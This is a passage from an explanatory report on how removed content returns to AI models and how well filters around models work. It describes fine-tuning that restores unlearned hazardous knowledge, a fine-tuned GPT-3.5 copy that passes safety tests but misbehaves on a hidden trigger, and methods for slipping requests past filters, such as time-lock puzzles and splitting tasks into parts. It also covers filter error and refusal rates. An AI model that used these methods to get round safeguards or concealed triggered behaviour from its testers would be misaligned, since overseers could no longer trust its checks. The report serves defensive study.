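where P and Q are the probabilities that the oracle and the copying model give to token v. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell almost to zero, so by its outputs the bilingual model appeared never to have learned Korean. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, it picked the language up much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The pattern was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

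Developers don't have an oracle to copy, since a developer who had one would release it. Real unlearning methods only approximate an oracle's outputs, and in this experiment even a perfect copy of the outputs left the knowledge in place. The language models tested had only 100 million parameters, but it is hard to see why a larger model would retain less of the knowledge while producing the same outputs.

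### Text that jogs the memory

If unlearning leaves associations in the weights, retraining on material that only touches on the subject may be enough to revive them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this on models that had unlearned the hazardous subjects in the WMDP benchmark. They retrained the models on general information from public articles, after checking that it contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 then rated the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. One model scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.09 after unlearning with GradDiff and 5.2 after retraining. Two other unlearning methods gave similar results.

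The scores measure how relevant and detailed an answer looked, not whether it was correct or would have helped anyone in a laboratory. Still, they show that the unlearned models' uninformative replies did not reliably indicate what remained in the weights.

Retraining a model on part of what it has unlearned can bring back the rest. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until it no longer produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never mentioned "Mark". The model produced the pair again in every test when the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests when they had contained it three times, and in none when they had contained it once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back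 "Mark".

It is less clear how closely the retraining text must relate to the forgotten subject. In the same experiment, English text that ended with "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of tests, a list of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. But *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance after two unlearning methods, one of them RMU. After RMU, however, Hu and colleagues could easily restore a model's ability to pick the right answer from a list, but not its ability to complete a sentence on the subject.

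*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) may explain some of these differences. It finds that the main cause of relearning from harmless data is rigid sentence structure in the forget set, and that a shared topic plays only a limited role. If a forget set puts every fact into the same kind of sentence, the model may mostly learn to suppress that kind of sentence, and training on harmless text with the same structure then undoes the suppression. In the paper's experiments, varying the sentence structure of the forget set consistently reduced this relearning. It also made unlearning faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities. If the finding holds up, developers could prevent much of the accidental relearning with little downside, though resisting somebody who trains the model on the forbidden subject itself is harder.

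### Erased pictures that come back

Concept erasure in image models has the same weakness. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the resulting models on pictures that did not show the erased subject. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they used pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which software still recognised the unwanted content, before and after this fine-tuning.

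| Method | 100 celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Violence, hate, self-harm and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | erasure ruined the model |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
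| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD, a method by Gandikota and colleagues, steers a model away from a named concept. Each figure averages three runs, which sometimes varied a great deal, and several methods had erased little to begin with. Even so, a model can't learn one actor's face from photographs of other actors, so the faces must have remained in the weights.

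Fine-tuning barely affected UCE, which suggests that the accidental return of removed content isn't inevitable in practice. UCE edits the connection between prompt and picture so that a celebrity's name leads to a general idea such as "a person". This works for concepts that depend on a particular word, but it failed on violence and hate, where about 65% of the test pictures were still unsafe before any fine-tuning. UCE probably also leaves the celebrity's face in the weights, since it changes only what the name leads to.

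Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that some models that had unlearned cars drew one after fine-tuning when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. Four methods, including UCE, had faults of this kind.

To explain why unrelated pictures matter, they analysed a much simplified diffusion model in which every operation is linear. Think of the erased concept as a set of directions in which the weights can move. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how far these directions overlap with those in which the new pictures push the weights. The push along the erased directions is then at least

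2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where α is the share of the original picture that remains at a given stage of noising. With half the picture left and an overlap of only 0.01, the bound is about 0.14. It reaches zero only if there is no overlap or no noise. The size of the resulting change also depends on the data, and can be large along directions in which the fine-tuning pictures vary little.

The bound shows that fine-tuning disturbs the weights connected with the erased concept, but does not show that those weights return to their old values. Suriyakumar and colleagues also do not establish whether the analysis applies to real, non-linear models.

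A later paper, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), fine-tuned models on pictures of the concepts that had been erased from them. This restored the concepts, and the paper concludes that erasure often leaves the underlying representations largely intact. But fine-tuning can also teach a model a new concept, as Creţu and colleagues showed with a Pokémon character that their model had never seen. Restoration is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge when the training pictures show the erased concept.

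### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build resistance to fine-tuning into the model. The best-known attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning. Then, during further training, a simulated adversary repeatedly fine-tunes the model to regain the forbidden knowledge, and the developer adjusts the original weights so that the adversary gets less out of it. The training minimises

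λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The term L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its general abilities. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the adversary's predictions bad, it learned to make them very bad for the first few fine-tuning steps, but the adversary then recovered. When they instead rewarded the model for keeping the predictions uncertain, the simulated adversary eventually failed at every step.

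The TAR paper tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in training. TAR resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps and clearly outperformed 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability. The paper assumed an adversary with limited resources, such as enough for 500 steps, and argued that one able to spend a large share of the original training cost could build an unprotected model anyway.

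TAR did less well in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that Che and colleagues (2025) and a 2024 team led by Qi both found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to apply. Deeb and Roger note that the original TAR paper had already found the method vulnerable to a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. They also tested RepNoise, another method meant to withstand fine-tuning. After trying a wide enough range of settings, they recovered as much knowledge from the protected model as from the unprotected one.

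TAR trains a model to resist the attacks its developer simulated, but attackers can use others. A claim that the model resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps therefore deserves little weight until outsiders have tried to refute it.

### Models that never had the knowledge

Filtering the training data has held up much better against fine-tuning. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, which works much like RMU, to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

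The researchers first fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The circuit-breaking safeguards quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This test is similar to the oracle control, but at a more realistic size. The articles could not have taught either kind of model the missing biology, so any knowledge of it that returned was already in the weights.

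The next test fine-tuned the filtered models on the forbidden subject itself, using about 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards applied after training had withstood. The test stopped there, so it is unknown how much more training would have overcome that resistance.

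O'Brien and colleagues chose their test questions more carefully than most. They found that always picking the longest answer in WMDP's biology section gets 46% right, well above chance. A model that learns this habit during fine-tuning would appear to have regained knowledge it still lacks. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that didn't show the options side by side. The filtered models looked weak against one attack, which manipulates a model's internal activations, but only on multiple-choice questions. A similar learned shortcut may explain this.

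Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave better protection against some attacks than either measure alone. Adding deliberately false information about biological threats to the training data gave no such benefit. Models trained on it learned the real facts slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but they often scored higher on the test, perhaps because the false information made them focus more on biology.

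Distillation after unlearning also helps models resist relearning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, newly trained student models did so far better than the unlearned models they had copied. UNDO is a version that needs less computation and starts from damaged weights. When it was used to remove Korean, resistance grew roughly in line with the computation used. Two other methods designed to withstand fine-tuning, including RepNoise, deteriorated much more over 500 steps. UNDO also slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B across seven kinds of attack. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were fine-tuned for 20 times as many steps, so nobody yet knows whether distilled models would last as long.

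### What relearning costs

Relearning suppressed knowledge takes very little computation compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. At the rate of their fine-tuning test, 300 steps would use about 9 million tokens, or about 0.0017% of that. The full test of 10,000 steps used about 0.06% and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia data-centre chips. Filtering therefore made the knowledge much harder to restore, but so far researchers have shown only that restoring it takes more than about 0.06% of the original training. Creţu and colleagues suggested that an effective defence should make altering a model about as laborious as training one from scratch, and no result here comes near that.

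O'Brien and colleagues doubt that computing time would stop anyone, because whoever can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. They think the real obstacle is the training material. The WMDP's makers say its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute, though nobody has measured how the effort put into the data relates to the result.

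This obstacle protects only models that lack the knowledge, since a model whose knowledge was only suppressed can relearn it from a few examples or from public articles. It also applies mainly to specialist knowledge. Ordinary pictures of children, which are easy to find, were enough to undo most of the effect of the child filter that Creţu and colleagues tested. Only one person has to restore an open-weight model, because that person can publish the altered copy for others to use.

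### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

A model can relearn removed content even if its weights are secret, provided the company that runs it sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Qi and colleagues altered GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Hu and colleagues count customers of such services among the people who could make an unlearned model relearn.

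The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, but Qi and colleagues found gaps in that defence. OpenAI's fine-tuning checks let through all 100 of their openly harmful examples. Three standard moderation tools flagged only 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged every example, which suggests that better checks were already possible. But it missed another set of ten examples with no overtly harmful content, and these raised the share of worst-rated replies from zero to 87.3%. Inspection also means reading customers' data, which may be confidential, and it can't remove the risk that comes from fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca.

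The provider can also mix its own safety examples into every customer's training data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced the share of replies given the worst rating from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. Another safeguard is to test each finished copy before the customer gets access to it. Qi and colleagues produced a copy that would have done fairly well in such a test, with 4.2% of its replies given the worst rating, but the share rose to 63.3% when requests contained a hidden trigger.

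The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and OpenAI's checks may have improved since 2023. A provider can also close a customer's account or withdraw the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not a filter that runs outside the model, so customers cannot train away any screening the provider applies to requests and answers.

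## What filters around a model can and cannot catch

If a user reintroduces unlearned knowledge through the prompt, a filter outside the model can still block it. But the filter has to recognise the forbidden content, so providers tend to check at several points. In its April 2026 account of ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI describes classifiers that screen the text of a request, others that screen any pictures the user uploads, and a check on the generated picture before the user sees it. The September version keeps these checks and adds further safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

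A filter can search for an exact string of characters, compare a file with known illegal files, or estimate from the content whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Only the exact-string search comes with a guarantee, and that guarantee doesn't cover variations of the string.

### Exact strings

If a newspaper wants a chatbot never to reproduce a particular sentence, the provider can store the sentence, compare every answer with it and discard any answer that contains it. As long as the filter has no bugs and checks every answer, no user will see the sentence, whatever the prompt and however many times they try.

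In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a block of this kind for memorised text. Each time the model proposed a token, their program checked whether that token would complete a sequence of words from the training data. If so, the model had to choose a different one. They stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can give false positives but not false negatives, so the method blocked every listed sequence and a few harmless ones.

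The filter did not prevent near copies, because the model could change a word or a punctuation mark and then continue with the memorised passage. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that could still produce near copies of public code despite an optional filter against copying it.

Adding paraphrases to a blocklist covers only a small share of the possible rewordings. If ten words in a sentence can each take three forms, the sentence has 3^10, or 59,049, versions, even with the word order unchanged. Blocking exact text works best when the precise characters matter, as with a password or a bank account number.

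### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Within days, Ars Technica and other outlets had found several more names that triggered the same error. They included those of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment.

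OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it made the name available again in early December. It also said ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, but gave few details about the other names.

ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" is the closest a chatbot has come to delisting. In both cases, the company attaches a block to a person's name and leaves the underlying information in place. But delisting removes one link from the search results for a name and leaves the others, including those about other people with the same name. The block in ChatGPT stopped every answer that contained the name, so ChatGPT could not have written a job application for a different David Mayer or sorted a teacher's class list that included one.

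The block was also too narrow for its apparent purpose, because a filter that looks only for his name would miss a false story about "the mayor" of a named town. Delisting avoids both problems because someone at the search company examines a particular page and decides whether it concerns the person who complained. ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, so there is no fixed page to examine.

### Known pictures and new ones

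Hash matching, which AI providers have taken over from search engines and social networks, recognises resized or recompressed copies that an exact block would miss. In a 2025 account of its child-safety work, OpenAI says it uses hash matching for known CSAM and a classifier from Thorn for uploads that may be new. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse material from technology companies, also offers a list of AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. A generated picture can therefore be added to a list once analysts have catalogued it.

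Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for editing. A newly generated picture has no entry on any hash list, so the service has to use a classifier to check it.

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, describe two ways to build a filter that detects child abuse images. A developer can train it on confirmed abuse images, which requires working with an organisation such as NCMEC because possessing the images is usually a crime. Or the developer can combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, neither of which needs illegal training data. This combination can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It also misses any image that either tool gets wrong. In a hypothetical case where the nudity detector correctly flags 95% of the relevant images,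 the age software correctly flags 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 85.5%.

Fewer than five classifiers that detect new CSAM were on the market in April 2026, and buyers usually could not find out which approach a product used or how often it failed. François and colleagues want developers to publish error rates, and complain that "no one can say how well those algorithms work".

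### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier typically gives each picture a score, and the filter blocks pictures that score above a threshold the provider chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. If forbidden pictures are rare, most blocked pictures can be harmless even when the filter misclassifies only a small share of either kind.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a service generates 10 million images a day, of which 100 are forbidden. Its filter catches 95% of the forbidden images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The filter then blocks 95 forbidden images and misses five. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of the images it blocks are forbidden.

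In general, if b is the share of images that are forbidden, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless images that it flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The next table keeps the same filter and changes only how common forbidden images are.

| Forbidden images | Caught per 10 million | Missed per 10 million | Wrongly blocked per 10 million | Correct alerts |
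|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 500 | about 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

A developer who tests an accurate filter on a collection in which one picture in ten is forbidden will find that nearly all its alerts are correct. On ordinary traffic, where forbidden pictures are much rarer, a larger share of its alerts may be false.

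Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what the service does after an alert. If it just withholds the picture, 99.9% of harmless requests still work, and a user who is wrongly blocked can try again. If it closes the account or reports the user to the authorities, it would accuse about a hundred innocent people for every guilty one. A person could check each alert first, but at 30 seconds per picture the checks would take 84 hours of work a day, much of it spent looking at disturbing material.

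A second classifier can reduce that work. If it checks only the flagged pictures, has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 forbidden pictures and only ten of the 10,000 harmless ones. Ninety per cent of the remaining alerts will be correct. However, the service will miss ten forbidden pictures a day instead of five, unless it still withholds everything the first classifier flagged and uses the second only to decide what a person should review. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

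### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published a model card (a document describing a model's training data, performance and limitations) for a new CSAM classifier (OpenAI, 2026). With NCMEC's help, OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted data from past cases. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls the card the first of its kind, so outsiders had little to compare it with.

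OpenAI tested the classifier on user-uploaded images and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also found that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. For every 100 images that the existing tool flags, the new one flags 52 containing roughly the same number of abusive images, so the share of correct alerts rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9.

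Neither figure measures how often an alert is correct. If 5 of the old tool's 100 alerts were correct, 5 of the new tool's 52 are, and more than 90% of its alerts are still false. If 40 were correct before, 40 of 52 are now, and 12 are false. Both cases fit the published reduction of 48%. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, citing The Hill, describes the 48% as a drop in false alerts, while Business Standard and Newsroom America apply it to all images that need review. These are different quantities, since false alerts in the second case fall by 80%, from 60 to 12.

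Three companies that tried the classifier early provided further numbers:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alerts as new CSAM |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children |

fal's figure covers only the alerts about which the classifier was most confident, and it says nothing about abusive images that the classifier missed. It also depends on how common abuse images are among those fal checks. If only one image in 100,000 were forbidden, as in the earlier example, a classifier that caught 95% of them could flag only about one harmless image in 270,000 and still have 72% of its alerts confirmed. Another service that adopts the classifier should not expect the same percentage.

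The model card also reports how performance varies with the estimated age, race and sex of the person in the picture. The main signal failed to flag 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing a Black person, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups. It was therefore about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image if the person was tagged as Black, a difference that an overall detection rate would not show.

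Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap will carry over to real use only if the test images are representative, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. OpenAI also relies on data from other organisations, which may explain part of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar gaps in competing products, whose makers publish nothing comparable. A provider that knows about such a gap can send more of the affected images to human reviewers.

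OpenAI stresses that people must review the classifier's results. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers the tool free, but only to organisations that it has approved and that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source safety software, supplies a free program for both tasks. The card also lists limitations that affect the whole field, including the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. The main comparison used uploaded images, so it doesn't establish how well the classifier would check a generator's output, although the classifier does have a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

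### What the impossibility proofs assume

Better data and larger classifiers should reduce these errors, but some computer scientists have proved that in certain settings no filter can eliminate them.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023). A language model can write computer programs, and a filter that judges meaning would have to work out what those programs do, which no method can do for every program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program deletes the user's files. One could then take any program that doesn't delete files and add a command at the end that does. The new program would delete files only if the original finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can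 do this.

The result assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the filter must never pass a harmful program or block a harmless one. A filter that rejects every program it can't verify would let no harmful ones through, but it would also block many useful ones. The proof also barely applies to pictures, because an abuse image has a fixed number of pixels and a trained person can usually recognise it by looking.

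Glukhov and colleagues also point out that some content is harmful only in combination. Software that locks someone's files for ransom needs to search a disk and encrypt data, and backup programs do both. A user could ask for each part separately and assemble them later. Each part is harmless alone, so there is no basis for a filter that checks one answer at a time to block any of them. Even a filter that checked a user's whole history would miss parts that came from another account or another company. This method works only if the user knows how to divide the task and combine the results, so a filter still hinders people without that skill. Splitting a request into harmless parts also helps much less when someone wants a single forbidden picture.

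*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. A version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a long computation of fixed length to open.

Solving the standard puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. If the starting number is 2, N is 77 and there are ten squarings, anyone who doesn't know the primes has to work through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and so can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is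 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, and cryptographers believe that nobody can skip the squarings without knowing the primes.

In the proof, a prompt contains a harmful request locked in such a puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle. A filter that runs significantly faster can't solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The filter must therefore either let the harmful prompt through or reject harmless ones too. Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter allowed to rewrite prompts faces similar limits.

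The proof assumes that the filter can send the model questions during its training but lacks full access to the model's weights once in use. It shows only that some models cannot be protected this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They defend assuming a weaker filter by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would be just as hard to trust and could replace the model. Two further theorems cover filters with more computing time, but in both, the model cooperates with the malicious user using secret or public keys.

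A separate theorem limits filters on answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model, there is another that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the original model's answers. The theorem applies where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. That is true of most pictures of small children being abused, but not of a sexual image of someone who might be 17 or 19.

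### Everyday performance

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every computer virus without error, but companies still install antivirus software. The proofs about AI filters likewise show that failures must exist in some settings, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary user would meet one. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen attackers exploit weaknesses that had seemed artificial. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical oddity. Such cases are a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but measured error rates are a better guide to how useful a filter is.

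The most detailed error rates from a developer are for filters on text about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested classifiers that screen both prompts and answers. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the service took about 24% more computation. A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a lower refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily requests.

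People who want forbidden content keep looking for what a filter misses, so it fails against them more often than its error rate on ordinary traffic suggests. When Anthropic invited the public to defeat a version of its classifiers in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge. That may be a good result if the filter only needs to stop most people, but it would be a poor one if a single success did irreparable damage.

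The 2026 system also falls outside the setting of Ball and colleagues' proof, because part of the system reads the activations inside the main model. That part reuses work the model has already done, so it needs less computing power of its own. A company that runs its own model can do this, but an outside firm that sees only prompts and answers can't. The system is therefore compatible with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters without access to the model's internals cannot ensure safety.

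A filter doesn't always need to be as powerful as the model it guards. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for moderating text, OpenAI compared them with larger systems on two public collections of labelled text. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct, P, with the share of forbidden texts that the filter catches, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

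The model with 20 billion parameters scored 82.9% and 79.9%, and the one with 120 billion scored 82.9% and 79.3%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 79.8% and 81.0%. On everyday material, the smallest filter did about as well as a far more capable model, though none of them did very well. With an F1 of 83% and equal precision and recall, a filter misses about one forbidden text in six, and about one in six of its alerts is false. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computation, which matters for a filter that has to check every message.

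A provider can also make up for some of a filter's errors by acting on its alerts. Since November 2026, when someone tries to obtain abuse material, ChatGPT has removed the conversation, shown a warning that points to specialist help, and suspended the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the authorities. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and that attempts are independent. A user then needs 20 attempts on average to get one past the filter, which takes little more than three minutes at ten seconds each. If each of the 19 blocked attempts leads to a 24-hour suspension, the user needs 19 days, and OpenAI would probably close the account long before then. Someone with many accounts would need less time, so the benefit depends partly on how hard it is to open a new one.

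### Running a model without its filter

None of these measures applies to people who run a downloaded model on their own computer. Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes it as a separate model for identifying sexual and other unsuitable images. The generator works just as well without it, and nobody else is alerted or can suspend the user.

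A more accurate classifier wouldn't change this. OpenAI's classifier couldn't accompany an open-weight model in the usual way, because the company does not give it to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material. The classifier could still catch a picture made on a private computer if someone later uploaded it to a service that screens its users' images.

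## Where the search comparison holds and where it fails

Search filters also miss illegal material and hide harmless pages, so these mistakes are not unique to AI. A bigger difference is that a search company deletes an entry from an index, while an AI provider has to change a model's weights or check every answer. The table compares a search engine with the two kinds of model on six points.

| | Search engine | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
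|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a separate item to remove? | Yes, an address in the index | Only for memorised works, and nobody knows where in the weights they are | As for a hosted model |
| Did the content exist before the request? | Yes, on somebody's website | Usually not, unless the model memorised it or found it on the web | Usually not, unless the model memorised it |
| How does the company recognise it? | Lists of addresses, hash matching, classifiers for new material | Comparison with known works, hash matching for uploads, classifiers for new material | The same tools work, but only if the user runs them |
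| Who can enforce the block? | The search company | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Can a user undo it? | No, but users can visit the page directly | No, but users can reword the request | Yes |
| What does over-blocking cost? | A link to a page that stays online | A refused answer, or weaker abilities if the provider changed the weights | Weaker abilities for everyone who uses the altered version |

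The first point matters most because several of the others depend on it. If forbidden content is a separate item, somebody can check it once, put it on a list and delete it. The closest thing to such an item in a generative model is a memorised work.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the sample at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure titles and books whose authors were suing Meta.

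Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that a model, given a short passage from a book, continues with exactly the next 50 tokens. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

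By this measure, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table gives the share of a book's text that a model reproduces with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

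| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B also generated the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The claim that this model contains the book is therefore close to literally true, but the same claim about *Sandman Slim* would be wrong.

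To check their method, the researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage from one 2025 novel had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. At ten seconds per attempt, one computer would need around three billion years on average to produce it. A model is therefore practically unable to reproduce a book left out of its training data, unless the user supplies the text. Filtering was much less effective in the image models that Creţu and colleagues tested, which produced an image of a child wearing glasses within about a dozen requests.

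Even for text, the developer has to leave every copy out of the training data. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations that appear in many other places, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A search company also has to deal with copies at other addresses, but it can remove each one from its index as it turns up, without rebuilding the index.

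How much a model memorises depends partly on its developer. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%, though those two may not have been trained on the whole book. Cooper and colleagues add that removing duplicates from the training data is known to reduce memorisation, so a developer can limit the problem before training without excluding the books.

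### Books from hosted models

A hosted model may have memorised just as much, but its provider can block it from outputting the text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how well this worked by trying to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order.

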